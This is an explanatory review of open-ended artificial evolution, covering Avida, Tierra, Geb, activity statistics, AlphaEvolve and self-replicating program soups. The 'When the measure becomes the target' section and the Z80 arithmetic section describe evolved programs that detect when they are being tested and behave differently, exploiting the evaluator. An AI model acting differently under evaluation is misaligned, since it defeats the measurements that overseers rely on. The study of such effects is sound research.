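The populations in the last row had plenty of chances. They tried an average of 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster.

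In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and it lost that ability if any one of 35 of them was removed. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. Selection had preserved them because the simpler functions were rewarded. Without those rewards, mutations would have broken up that code long before EQU evolved.

Just before EQU appeared, a mutation destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the descendant that performed EQU, the descendant could no longer do so.

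Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had unfairly favored their result by rewarding convenient intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, because complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good answer for biology, but it doesn't help someone who wants a universal criterion, because in Avida people worked out how many NANDs each function needs and set the rewards to match. Adami and Brown had done something similar in 1994 to evolve programs that could add. They gave 100 units of processor time for a correct sum, but also 30 for repeating an input unchanged and 7 for each instruction that read or wrote a number. Designers who add task rewards to a soup, a pool of programs that can overwrite one another, face the same problem.

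But the list of steps does not have to be exact. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in every case. The overall success rate was lower than with the full list, but the difference was small enough to be chance. So the designers had to reward enough abilities for some route to EQU to exist, but they did not need to know the route.

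Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, argues that for ambitious designs, writing the fitness function by hand defeats the purpose of using evolution. Suppose an engineer wants to evolve a camera. A score based only on whether a candidate takes pictures gives no guidance, because nearly every early candidate takes none. To give guidance, the score must reward a lens, a shutter and a light-tight box in a workable order. An engineer who knows enough to write that score has already done much of the work of designing a camera.

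Toffoli thinks natural selection avoids the difficulty because it isn't aimed at any particular result. Cheetahs became fast, but stealth or a different metabolism might also have given them an advantage, and we would then have admired them for that. Breeders who insist on speed give up most of those options.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method can succeed on every problem without hints. A method that does better than another on some class of problems does worse on the rest, and averaged over every possible problem, all methods perform equally well.

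A small example shows why. Suppose there are three candidates, each of which can score 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to assign the scores. The first candidate a method tests scores 1 in four of the eight cases, whichever candidate it is. The second scores 1 in two of the remaining four, again whichever it is. So every method that never repeats a test finds a candidate that scores 1 within two tests in six of the eight cases.

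The theorem covers every possible problem, and in almost all of them the scores are scattered over the candidates at random, so a good candidate's neighbours are no better than any other candidate's. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, start from a sharper version of the theorem. All methods perform equally well over a set of problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that reshuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the set.

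Many natural sets of problems don't meet this condition. Suppose the target in Mitchell's eight-bit example is an unknown string, and the score is the number of matching bits. Someone who flips each bit in turn and keeps the changes that raise the score will reach the target within nine tests. Guessing without repeats takes about 128 on average. But if the scores were shuffled at random among the 256 strings, flipping bits would on average be no better than guessing.

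The theorem therefore leaves room for a criterion that works in any world with the right kind of structure. In a simulated world with consistent physics, similar bodies tend to move in similar ways. In Avida, code for simple functions was useful for a harder one. A criterion might use regularities like these without naming any task. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready take the theorem to show that beating random search requires knowledge of the problem. The hope behind a universal criterion is that fairly general knowledge is enough. The 1997 theorem is also about finding the best value of a given score, so it doesn't apply directly to implicit selection, which has no such score.

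### Where hand-written scores succeed

Explicit scores work very well when a computer can check success automatically. The strongest recent results come from systems that use a large language model in place of random mutation. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. The system passes earlier programs from a database to language models, which propose changes. It then runs and scores the new versions and stores the best of those that work. To keep the population varied, it can evolve several groups separately or keep good programs of varying length and complexity.

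AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for about a fifth of more than fifty open mathematical problems, according to *AgentDiscover* (2026). Google has also used it to schedule work in data centres and simplify circuits for AI chips. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the same approach to the classic problem of how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold if, for example, no three rows and three columns meet only in ones. The search produced new bounds for several cases.

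The Zarankiewicz problem suits a hand-written score. A computer can count the ones and check for the forbidden pattern, so there is little room for loopholes, and it is fine for a run to stop once it finds the best possible grid. Missing intermediate steps are probably also less of a problem with a language model. Its training on a vast amount of human code and mathematics gives it what the no-free-lunch theorem would count as prior knowledge of the problem, so it can propose large, sensible changes where random mutation would need a reward for each small one.

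People still have to supply the score, and that can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity. The evolved programs improved less on held-out data than their scores during the search had suggested. The team usually started with a small run, worked out why the held-out results lagged behind, and then did a larger run. The paper recommends the method for problems that can be framed as optimising one or more numbers.

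Newer systems give the AI more control over the search. *AgentDiscover* describes one, Meta-Harness, that has no fixed selection rule. A coding agent reads every earlier version and decides what to change next, but it still relies on each version's scores.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that AI research systems can only work in fields that have evaluators. Complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack cheap, clear ones. Open-ended evolution has the same problem because, as Ray argued, designers can't foresee everything worth rewarding.

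## How can we tell whether evolution is still producing anything new?

Designers can't list every success in advance, just as they can't list every reward, so they need a way to tell from the records of a run whether evolution is still producing something new. Constant change isn't enough evidence. Bedau and Packard, who built the world of food-seeking bugs, pointed out that a turbulent fluid changes endlessly without evolving, and that useless DNA can pile up in a population with no real effect. They proposed counting only new genes that organisms keep using. In their world, a gene is one entry in a bug's table of moves, and using it uses up food, so a gene that stays in use for many generations must on average bring in at least as much food as it uses up.

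### Counting what lasts

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, turned this idea into a test for any system with a record of what existed when. The researcher first chooses which "components" to count, such as genes, whole genotypes or families of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step it exists. Some versions also account for how widespread the component is. For example, Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, adds the number of living individuals instead of one.

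Diversity is the number of components present. Total activity is the sum of their counters, and mean activity is the total divided by diversity.

Some components last through luck, so Bedau and colleagues run a control called the neutral shadow. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, with the same mutation rate, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies. Because these choices are random, useful genes have no advantage in the shadow. Subtracting the shadow's activity from the real run's leaves the part that selection explains.

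In this invented example, letters are genes and the numbers after them are counters:

| Time | Real run | Diversity | Mean activity | Shadow | Shadow's mean activity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | 2 | 1.0 | A1, B1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | 2 | 2.0 | A2, B2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | A3, C1 | 2 | 2.0 | B3, X1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | A4, C2 | 2 | 3.0 | X2, Y1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | A5, C3, D1 | 3 | 3.0 | X3, Y2, Z1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

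The last statistic, new activity, covers components that have only just lasted long enough to look useful. Bedau and colleagues find the counter value that is equally likely in the real run and the shadow, and draw a narrow band around it. They add up the counters inside the band and divide by diversity. No shadow counter in the example gets past 3, so suppose the band contains only the value 4. At time 4, gene A reaches the band, and new activity is 4 divided by 2, or 2. It is zero at all other times, unless gene C survives to time 6, when it becomes positive again. New activity stays positive in the long run only if new genes keep appearing and surviving.

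Bedau and colleagues sorted long-term behaviour into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all the shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at some moderate settings |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

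A measure is "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. Diversity that rose forever but more and more slowly, like a logarithm, would count as bounded. Because the definition refers to infinite time, a finite run can only suggest whether a measure is unbounded.

### Which systems pass

Echo is a simulated world by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate according to how their strings of letters match. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, how often agents interact and how many resources they need to stay alive. Without mutation, a single genotype survives and its counter keeps rising, but the shadow's rises equally, so the difference is zero. At the highest mutation rates, almost every agent has its own genotype, so diversity is high but no genotype lasts. Between these extremes, Echo sometimes reached class 2 but never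 class 3. Standish reports that Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, also failed to reach class 3, as did Standish's own Ecolab, a mathematical model of competing species.

Bedau and colleagues studied life on Earth using two fossil catalogues, one with 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one with 3,358 families of marine animals. They started at the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, because earlier fossils are scarce. Diversity kept growing and new families kept appearing, while the mean age of families stayed bounded, which puts life on Earth in class 3. Nobody can run a shadow of the Earth, so they argued instead that a badly adapted family would probably die out before it left any fossils.

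They also acknowledged that there are more recent fossils to study than old ones, which exaggerates the rise. Standish adds a geological explanation, the breakup of a supercontinent. The number of species a continent supports grows roughly as its area to the power 0.3, so each sixth of a broken-up supercontinent would hold about 58% as many species as the whole. If nothing migrated between the pieces, the six together would hold 3.5 times the original number. By this rough estimate, the breakup would explain a good part of the growth in diversity since the Permian period, with little contribution from selection.

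These doubts are awkward because they concern the test's only clear positive case. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* that human culture is a second real example of open-ended evolution.

### Geb

The computer scientist Alastair Channon claims to have built an artificial system that passes such a test. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes the system, Geb, which has no food and no fitness function. Up to 400 agents live on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each has a neural network that grows during its life according to inherited rules and takes its inputs from its neighbours' networks. An agent can turn, move forward, mate with the agent in front of it or kill it.

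In Channon's system, agents start with a one-bit genotype. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to both mate and kill, and its members used signals to keep one another moving. Later, rebels evolved that detected those signals and turned to face the circling agents. Channon could not work out in detail what many of the later agents were doing.

Channon treated the parts of the growth rules that agents actually used as components. In a typical run of six million time steps, with over 580 million births, diversity levelled off because the program limits both the population and the size of the networks, but mean activity kept rising and new activity stayed positive. Channon calls this class 3b, in which activity per component grows without bound but diversity doesn't. Bedau and colleagues had allowed for that possibility but had never seen it.

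Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. After millions of steps, the shadow population no longer resembles the real one, so it can't show what luck would do to the real one. And if diversity is bounded, a single gene that never dies out, such as gene A in the example, is enough to make the mean rise forever.

The revised test resets the shadow to a copy of the real population every thousand steps and compares the two gene by gene. A gene gains a point if it survives in the real run but not in the shadow, and loses one if the reverse happens. Genes that make no difference are as likely to lose points as gain them, so the most negative score in a run shows how high a gene could score by chance. No score fell below −30, so Channon counted a gene as useful once it reached 30. The revised test also requires the median activity to keep rising, which a single gene that never dies out can't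 cause. Geb passed in 15 of 20 runs. In the others, the population almost died out or stopped reproducing, which Channon attributes to its small size.

Channon describes how Stout and Spector tried to get the revised test to class systems that nobody would call lifelike as unbounded. They used populations that changed only by chance, fixed fitness functions, and fitness functions that they switched at regular intervals, but none succeeded. They concluded that a score can produce lasting innovation only if it is always changing while old innovations stay useful, which they called "a tall order". A universal criterion in the form of a score would have to meet the same requirements.

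The subtraction can change the conclusion. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied Channon's version to a world in which agents survive by eating one another. Before subtraction, total activity seemed unbounded in 8 of 20 runs, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8. Afterward, it was bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was almost always zero. They judged the curves by eye and counted only genes, so counting individuals or species might give a different result.

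Geb has passed the revised test, but it is not comparable to nature. Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, measured the complexity of Geb's agents by the number of genes active in an agent's development, and found that it grows only with the logarithm of the limits on population and network size. If the trend held, a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would produce at most about 53 active genes per agent. Humans, mice and nematode worms each have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Channon still counts Geb as the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the test, but wants a successor whose creatures people can understand by watching them. Without one, the evidence that anything new is evolving is entirely statistical.

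### What counts as interesting?

Researchers also disagree about which kinds of novelty matter. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, list four things that an open-ended system might keep generating. They call the list the Tokyo categories, after the city that hosted a workshop on the subject:

1. interesting new kinds of entities and interactions
2. evolution of evolvability, meaning changes in the capacity to evolve
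3. major transitions, such as the origin of many-celled bodies
4. semantic evolution, in which meanings change, as when people combine the tags on a website in new ways

One system can show several of these at once, and Packard and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how best to divide up the subject.

They admit that "interesting" makes the first category vague and subjective, but it is hard to exclude trivial novelty without it. Hintze built a very simple system that never stops producing new entities, all statistically much alike, much as a random number generator never runs out of new numbers. Bedau and others applied a learning algorithm to a stream of patents, and counted a new cluster of technology as interesting if it was distinct enough for the algorithm to detect. Channon's procedure counts an entity as interesting if it contains a gene that has passed the threshold for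 usefulness. This is precise, but it leaves out any novelty that brings no advantage.

Activity statistics can also count only the kinds of component chosen beforehand. Bedau and colleagues recognised this weakness but thought that a big innovation at one level would usually show up at others. For example, the origin of multicellular life would show up in statistics about cell types. According to *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), however, Stepney and Hickinbotham hold that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined in advance.

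The MODES toolbox, software by Dolson, Ofria and colleagues, doesn't require building a shadow for each system. It keeps only components whose descendants persist for a substantial number of generations, then measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological variety. Measuring change separately from novelty is useful because the rock-paper-scissors population keeps changing without producing anything new. Channon objects that a component can persist by luck, which a filter for persistence alone can't detect.

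### Surprising, but learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring open-endedness relative to a specified observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as organisms, designs or scientific papers. The observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones, and a loss function fixed in advance measures the error. By this definition, the system is open-ended for that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable.

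ℓ(t, T) is an observer's expected error on artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. Novelty means that for any t and any later T, there is a still later artifact on which the observer's expected error is larger. Learnability means that the error on any given artifact T falls as t rises. For example, if ℓ(t, T) = T − t, the observer's error after one artifact is 1 on the second, 2 on the third and so on without limit, so the sequence is novel. The error on the tenth artifact is 9 after one artifact, 8 after two and 1 after nine, so the sequence is also learnable.

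Random noise on a television stops being novel once an observer has learned its distribution, because there is nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the sequence isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system is still producing anything new depends on who is observing it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, an engineering student could, and an alien who knew far more about aircraft would find nothing novel in them. AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off. The definition still depends on what is considered interesting, because the choice of loss function determines which features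 of an artifact are worth predicting.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They work with bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn that much on average. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

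Most standard bandits fail this test. With eight actions, three bits are enough to identify the best one, however much else there is to learn. Zhu and Van Roy built one that passes, the "insatiable linear bandit". It works like an endless row of switches with hidden values, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. An action turns on any finite number of switches, and the reward is the sum of their values plus some noise. Turning on an unknown switch lowers the reward on average, but about one in six has a positive value, so learning about more switches always makes a higher reward possible. A version that squeezes rewards between 0 and 1 is still open-ended, because each small improvement takes more information.

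Both definitions explain what was wrong with rewarding ever longer strings of ones. An observer soon predicts the strings perfectly, and raising the score requires no new information. But Zhu and Van Roy assume that the environment supplies a reward, so their definition does not apply directly to a world with implicit selection.

### When the measure becomes the target

Selecting for one of these quantities can favour class 1 systems, which have no adaptive activity. In Echo, raising the mutation rate until almost every agent is unique increases diversity, and switching mutation off increases mean activity, before subtraction, because one genotype persists indefinitely. Both settings belong to class 1.

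Rewarding surprise fails in a similar way. Hughes and colleagues describe "stochastic traps", in which an agent that seeks out whatever it can't predict gets stuck on random noise. Their definition removes the noise by averaging over it, but in practice an agent can only estimate that average. They also distinguish an outside observer from a "proxy observer", whose judgments feed back into the system and improve it. AlphaGo, the Go program that trained by playing against itself, was a proxy observer of its own play.

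Stout and Spector failed to break the activity test, but this is only limited reassurance because they tried just a handful of systems that they had designed themselves. Selecting for a high score on the test would favour organisms that exploit its weaknesses in every generation, much as Avida's organisms evolved to recognise Ofria's test environment. Anyone who makes novelty or complexity the selection criterion therefore needs a measure of success that plays no part in selection.

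## What evolves when programs only have to copy themselves?

If organisms exploit whatever a designer measures, the designer can respond by measuring nothing. The designer fills a computer's memory with programs that copy themselves, limits the space and running time, and lets copying determine which programs persist. This method uses implicit selection alone. It applies to any program that can copy itself and has no score to retune, so its value as a universal criterion depends on what it produces.

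### Tierra

The best-known test is Tierra, a simulated computer from the early 1990s whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray compares processor time to energy and memory to living space. Each program, or creature, has its own simulated processor, which runs a few instructions per turn. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting creatures from the top of a queue. New creatures join at the bottom and move up when their instructions cause errors, so faulty programs tend to be deleted sooner.

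The ancestor, which Ray wrote by hand, has 80 instructions. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and allocates a block of memory of that length. Then it copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and releases the copy, which gets its own processor. The first copy takes 839 processor steps. Variation comes from random bit flips, in memory and during copying, and from instructions that occasionally give a slightly wrong result.

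Because ordinary machine code is brittle, Ray designed a more forgiving language with only 32 instructions. A jump in this language uses a short pattern instead of an address. The processor searches nearby memory for the complementary pattern and continues from there. Creatures can write only in their own blocks of memory, but they can read and run one another's code.

Ray describes how organisms in such a world create their own fitness functions. At first, they can do better only by copying themselves with less processor time. Once one organism happens to exploit another, selection also acts on exploitation and on defences against it. Because the other organisms evolve too, Ray expected increases in diversity and complexity to lead to further increases.

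### Parasites and their successors

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and a single flipped bit could create one. The ancestor marks the start of its copying code with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. If a mutation turns the first pattern into the second, the creature calculates a length of 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring has no copying code, but it can jump to the copying code of a complete creature nearby, because the search for a pattern doesn't stop at the offspring's own boundary.

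The parasite has little more than half as much code to copy as its host, so it outbreeds the host while hosts are common. When hosts become rare, most parasites have no copying code within reach. Their jumps fail, and the errors bring them closer to removal by the reaper. Parasite and ancestor can therefore coexist indefinitely, with populations that rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

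Some creatures with 79 instructions resisted this parasite, but a parasite with 51 instructions overcame the resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite's processor runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code keeps control of the processor and overwrites its record of which creature to copy, so the processor makes hyper-parasites from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives.

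In that population, a type of program with 61 instructions spread. It could reproduce only next to others of its kind, because its jumps landed in a neighbour's code. Cheaters with 27 instructions then invaded by lying between these cooperating programs and capturing their processors. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

Parasites also kept other types alive. Ray switched off mutation and started a community with 20 sizes of host, of which 8 remained after 30 million instructions. With one type of parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. This is good evidence that rich ecological relationships can arise without a score, although the rules had to allow for them. If Ray had stopped creatures from running each other's code, as well as from overwriting it, this kind of parasitism would have been impossible.

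### Where the runs levelled off

Tierra's creatures evolved many ways to get copied, but little else. When every creature received equal turns, short programs had the advantage, as short RNA molecules did in Spiegelman's test tubes. In several runs, the creatures shrank to a limit and stayed there, at 22 instructions in one run and at 27 and 30 in others. The smallest creature copied itself in 146 steps.

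Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, reports the same pattern for a different instruction set, with an ancestor of 82 instructions. Runs ended with creatures of 43, 35, 26, 24 and 23 instructions, and running them longer produced no significant further evolution. The larger survivors had evolved a technique that human programmers also use. The ancestor's copying loop copies one instruction, subtracts one from a counter, checks whether it has finished and jumps back. The creature with 43 instructions copies three instructions per pass, so it checks and jumps less often. It takes 3.33 steps to copy each instruction, against 8.39 for the ancestor.

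That is an intricate adaptation, but its only use is faster copying. It may not have been the best available, since this creature takes 143 steps to reproduce and a creature with 24 instructions takes only 95.

Ray could reverse the trend toward shorter genomes by changing how processor time depended on genome length. When processor time was proportional to length, genomes jumped from about 80 instructions to between 400 and 800. When the setting favoured large creatures, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions.

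Length is a poor guide to ability, so Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured how much information each genome contained. An instruction carries little information if changing it leaves the creature's interactions with other creatures the same. Over a run of six billion instructions, with processor time proportional to length, creatures grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not rise. The ancestor contained about 70 instructions' worth of information, while a 397-instruction creature that appeared 3.3 billion instructions into the run contained about 34 instructions' worth.

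Standish accepts that complexity might take longer to build up, but thinks that Tierra and Avida quickly exhaust a fairly simple environment. Selection in Tierra favored only more efficient copying, and the possible improvements ran out.

### Starting without an ancestor

Tierra began with a working replicator. A criterion for every stage of evolution must also work before anything copies itself, when selection for copying has nothing to act on.

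Researchers have tried to start from scratch since the 1950s. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nils Aall Barricelli put numbers in a row of 512 cells in 1953. Each number copied itself a distance equal to its value, and a rule decided what happened when two numbers landed in the same cell. Some numbers formed groups that reproduced together, and parasites that needed a host also appeared. Worlds with a single collision rule never became open-ended, while those with different rules in different patches stayed active for longer.

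In *Core-Evolution* (1989), Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues filled a ring of memory with random instructions from the programming game Core War and added constant noise. Human-written programs, including some designed for the game, were too brittle and died out. Where processor time was plentiful, clusters of 20 to 100 instructions that kept one another running sometimes evolved. Those runs started with a self-copying program, which soon broke down but left simple copying loops behind.

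In a later system called Amoeba, replicators did arise from random code. Its designers chose 32 instructions so that a random program would need nine essential ones to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven, because neighbours shared the pointers that mark which instruction runs next. In *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017) found that before any replicator existed, some instructions became more common in memory than others, and short sequences spread that could then combine into replicators.

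### The 2024 soup

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger soup, built at Google, of 131,072 (2^17) programs. Each program starts as 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the simulator pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte program, runs it for a limited time and splits it in two. It never adds, removes or scores programs. The main language, BFF, has ten commands, which move two pointers called heads, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head to the other, and repeat a stretch of code. Most of the 256 possible bytes do nothing. Code and data share the same space, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner.

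The researchers invented a measure called high-order entropy to detect when replicators take over. It equals the information per byte, calculated only from how often each byte value occurs, minus the compressed size of the whole soup in bits per byte. Random bytes carry 8 bits each and don't compress, so they score 8 − 8 = 0. A soup of identical programs made of 64 different bytes would score nearly 6, because each byte carries 6 bits but the repetition compresses to almost nothing. A soup of zeros scores 0. The measure therefore distinguishes copying from noise and uniformity, but a high score doesn't show that the programs can do anything besides copy.

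In one run, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tagged every byte, and programs copied the tag along with the byte. This let them trace the first replicator to a single interaction at epoch 2,354. That replicator could not handle zeros, and after a period of what they call "zero-poisoning", a new family of replicators took over.

They also stepped through a replicator from their runs to see how it works. One head reads the program from left to right, while the other writes to the partner from right to left. This copies the program backwards, but the program is a palindrome, so the copy matches the original.

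Each row of this table is based on 1,000 runs:

| Start | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairing | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random programs, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

The low figure for short runs suggests that replicators were rarely present at the start, and the second row shows that they can arise without mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. The last row shows that a lone replicator is fragile, because half the time it is the second program in its pair and the first may destroy it.

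Whether replicators emerge depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth that allows single-byte replicators, they took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, random programs never produced a replicator, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version. When they inserted one by hand, it often took over.

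Even in BFF, the designer supplies much of the machinery. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that in program soups, the interpreter that runs the code performs most of the role of the constructor in von Neumann's design. The ability to copy itself also doesn't guarantee that a program becomes common. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) describes a system in which, after a small change to the rules for starting programs, a replicator kept arising spontaneously but was only slightly more common than expected by chance.

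### Does pairing find replicators or only spread them?

In a takeover, a replicator appears and then spreads. The compression measure can't separate these two events, because it misses any replicator that dies out early. In July 2026, members of the same group published a re-analysis with a direct test. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) run a candidate program in *BFF* with a partner made of noise, run the resulting copy with fresh noise, and continue for five generations. They repeat the whole chain several times and count how many of the 64 bytes survive reliably. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 do.

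In their version of the soup, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so this amounts to about 5 million programs tested. They compared this with programs that never interact. In one procedure they drew all 64 bytes afresh each time, and in another they mutated existing programs, changing about one byte in 100. The table gives the average number of programs they tested for each replicator found:

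| How they chose the new bytes | Fresh programs | Mutated programs |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| Frequencies the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half commands, half other values | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 | 990,000 |

(The paper describes the best mixture as about 25 times more efficient than the soup, but this divides interactions by programs. In programs tested, 5 million against 94,000, the ratio is about 53.)

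The value 64 helps because it is the length of a program. Heads that start 64 positions apart are at the same place in the two halves of a pair, so a program can copy itself without first lining up the heads.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that pairing is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators. That seems right, but the comparison depends on what information is built into the random search. The soup needed far fewer programs than a search with all bytes equally likely. The procedures that beat it most clearly used byte mixtures tuned by people who knew which bytes are commands and how long a program is. The soup developed a moderately good mixture on its own, much as Amoeba's memory became biased before replicators appeared.

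Without pairing, a replicator can still arise by random mutation, but it can't spread because programs that never meet can't overwrite one another. Knierim and colleagues also ran the soup with a limit on the depth of new combinations that copying could build. Beyond that depth, a copy could not join bytes that had not been copied together before. Replicators still appeared, slightly later when the limit was very low, but they no longer took over. When copying was forbidden altogether, replicators took much longer to appear, but about 40% of runs still produced one within 50 million epochs.

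Selection for copying therefore explains what happens after the first replicator appears, but much less about how that replicator arises. Once replicators exist, these soups behave much like Tierra. In the 2024 experiments with code for the Z80, a real microprocessor, one kind of replicator after another swept across a grid of programs, and the later ones copied more reliably.

### Rewarding programs for arithmetic

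In the group's other paper of July 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues try to evolve programs that can do more than copy themselves. They start with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 niches, each a grid of 128 by 128. They assign each niche a polynomial for its programs to compute, such as 2n or n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to build multiplication from repeated addition.

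Before a program interacts, the simulator runs it alone on three numbers between 0 and 15. If all three answers are right, its chance of interacting rises from 0.3 to as much as 1, depending on how few steps it used. If it does interact, the simulator joins it with a partner and runs the pair, as in the 2024 soup. Unlike the extra processor time in Avida, this reward gives a program only a better chance to interact, and a program that can copy itself soon overwrites one that solves its task but can't.

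Replication and arithmetic both evolved from random bytes, often in the same programs. Across 2,000 runs of a million epochs each, most runs solved most of the 18 linear tasks. About 50 to 60% solved a typical quadratic task, and 4 to 7% solved each cubic task.

The tasks also changed how programs copied themselves. The earliest replicators were chains of load and push instructions, with each load-push pair copying two bytes into the partner. A chain needs all 32 bytes, which leaves no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as the chains spread. Later replicators needed only a few bytes because they used LDIR, a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. They took over even without tasks, partly because mutations broke them less often, but tasks made this happen faster.

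When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and its closest relatives, programs evolved a copying loop around a simpler instruction. This loop reliably replaced the chains when programs had tasks, but without tasks the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

The penalty for long calculations favoured programs that stop as soon as they have the answer. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently when tested. One of the processor's storage locations holds the input number, which is rarely zero, during a test, but always starts at zero during an interaction. Some programs used this difference to skip copying during the test, where copying achieves nothing and uses up steps. Avida's organisms had similarly evolved to recognise Ofria's test environment, though the result was harmless in these runs.

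Contact between niches was essential for the harder tasks. When 5% of partners were drawn from the whole population, solutions to easy tasks spread to niches with harder tasks and served as starting points there. Without this contact, niches solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. Giving one task the entire population, 32 times as many programs, didn't help, and neither did partial credit for nearly correct answers.

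Cicala and colleagues then traced which niches had seeded which, and used a common route, beginning with 2n and n² + n, as a training sequence for the whole population. This sequence worked much better on quadratic and cubic tasks than the more obvious n, n² and n³.

These results don't come from selection by copying alone. Cicala and colleagues chose the polynomials, the test, the size of the reward and the penalty, so there is explicit selection, though it controls only the chance to interact. The reward gives evolution a direction, but it isn't general, and it stops doing so when there are no tasks left to solve. A version with 64 niches reached sixth-degree polynomials, but progress of this kind depends on somebody extending the list of tasks. The list also had to include easy tasks, as Avida's list of logic functions did.

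Self-copying did not help with the arithmetic either. In a control in which the simulator did the copying, programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation. They solved the quadratic tasks in more than 96% of runs on average and the cubic ones in 21 to 31%. Programs that had to evolve their own copying reached solutions by more varied routes, but Cicala and colleagues say that this variety is not in itself an advantage.

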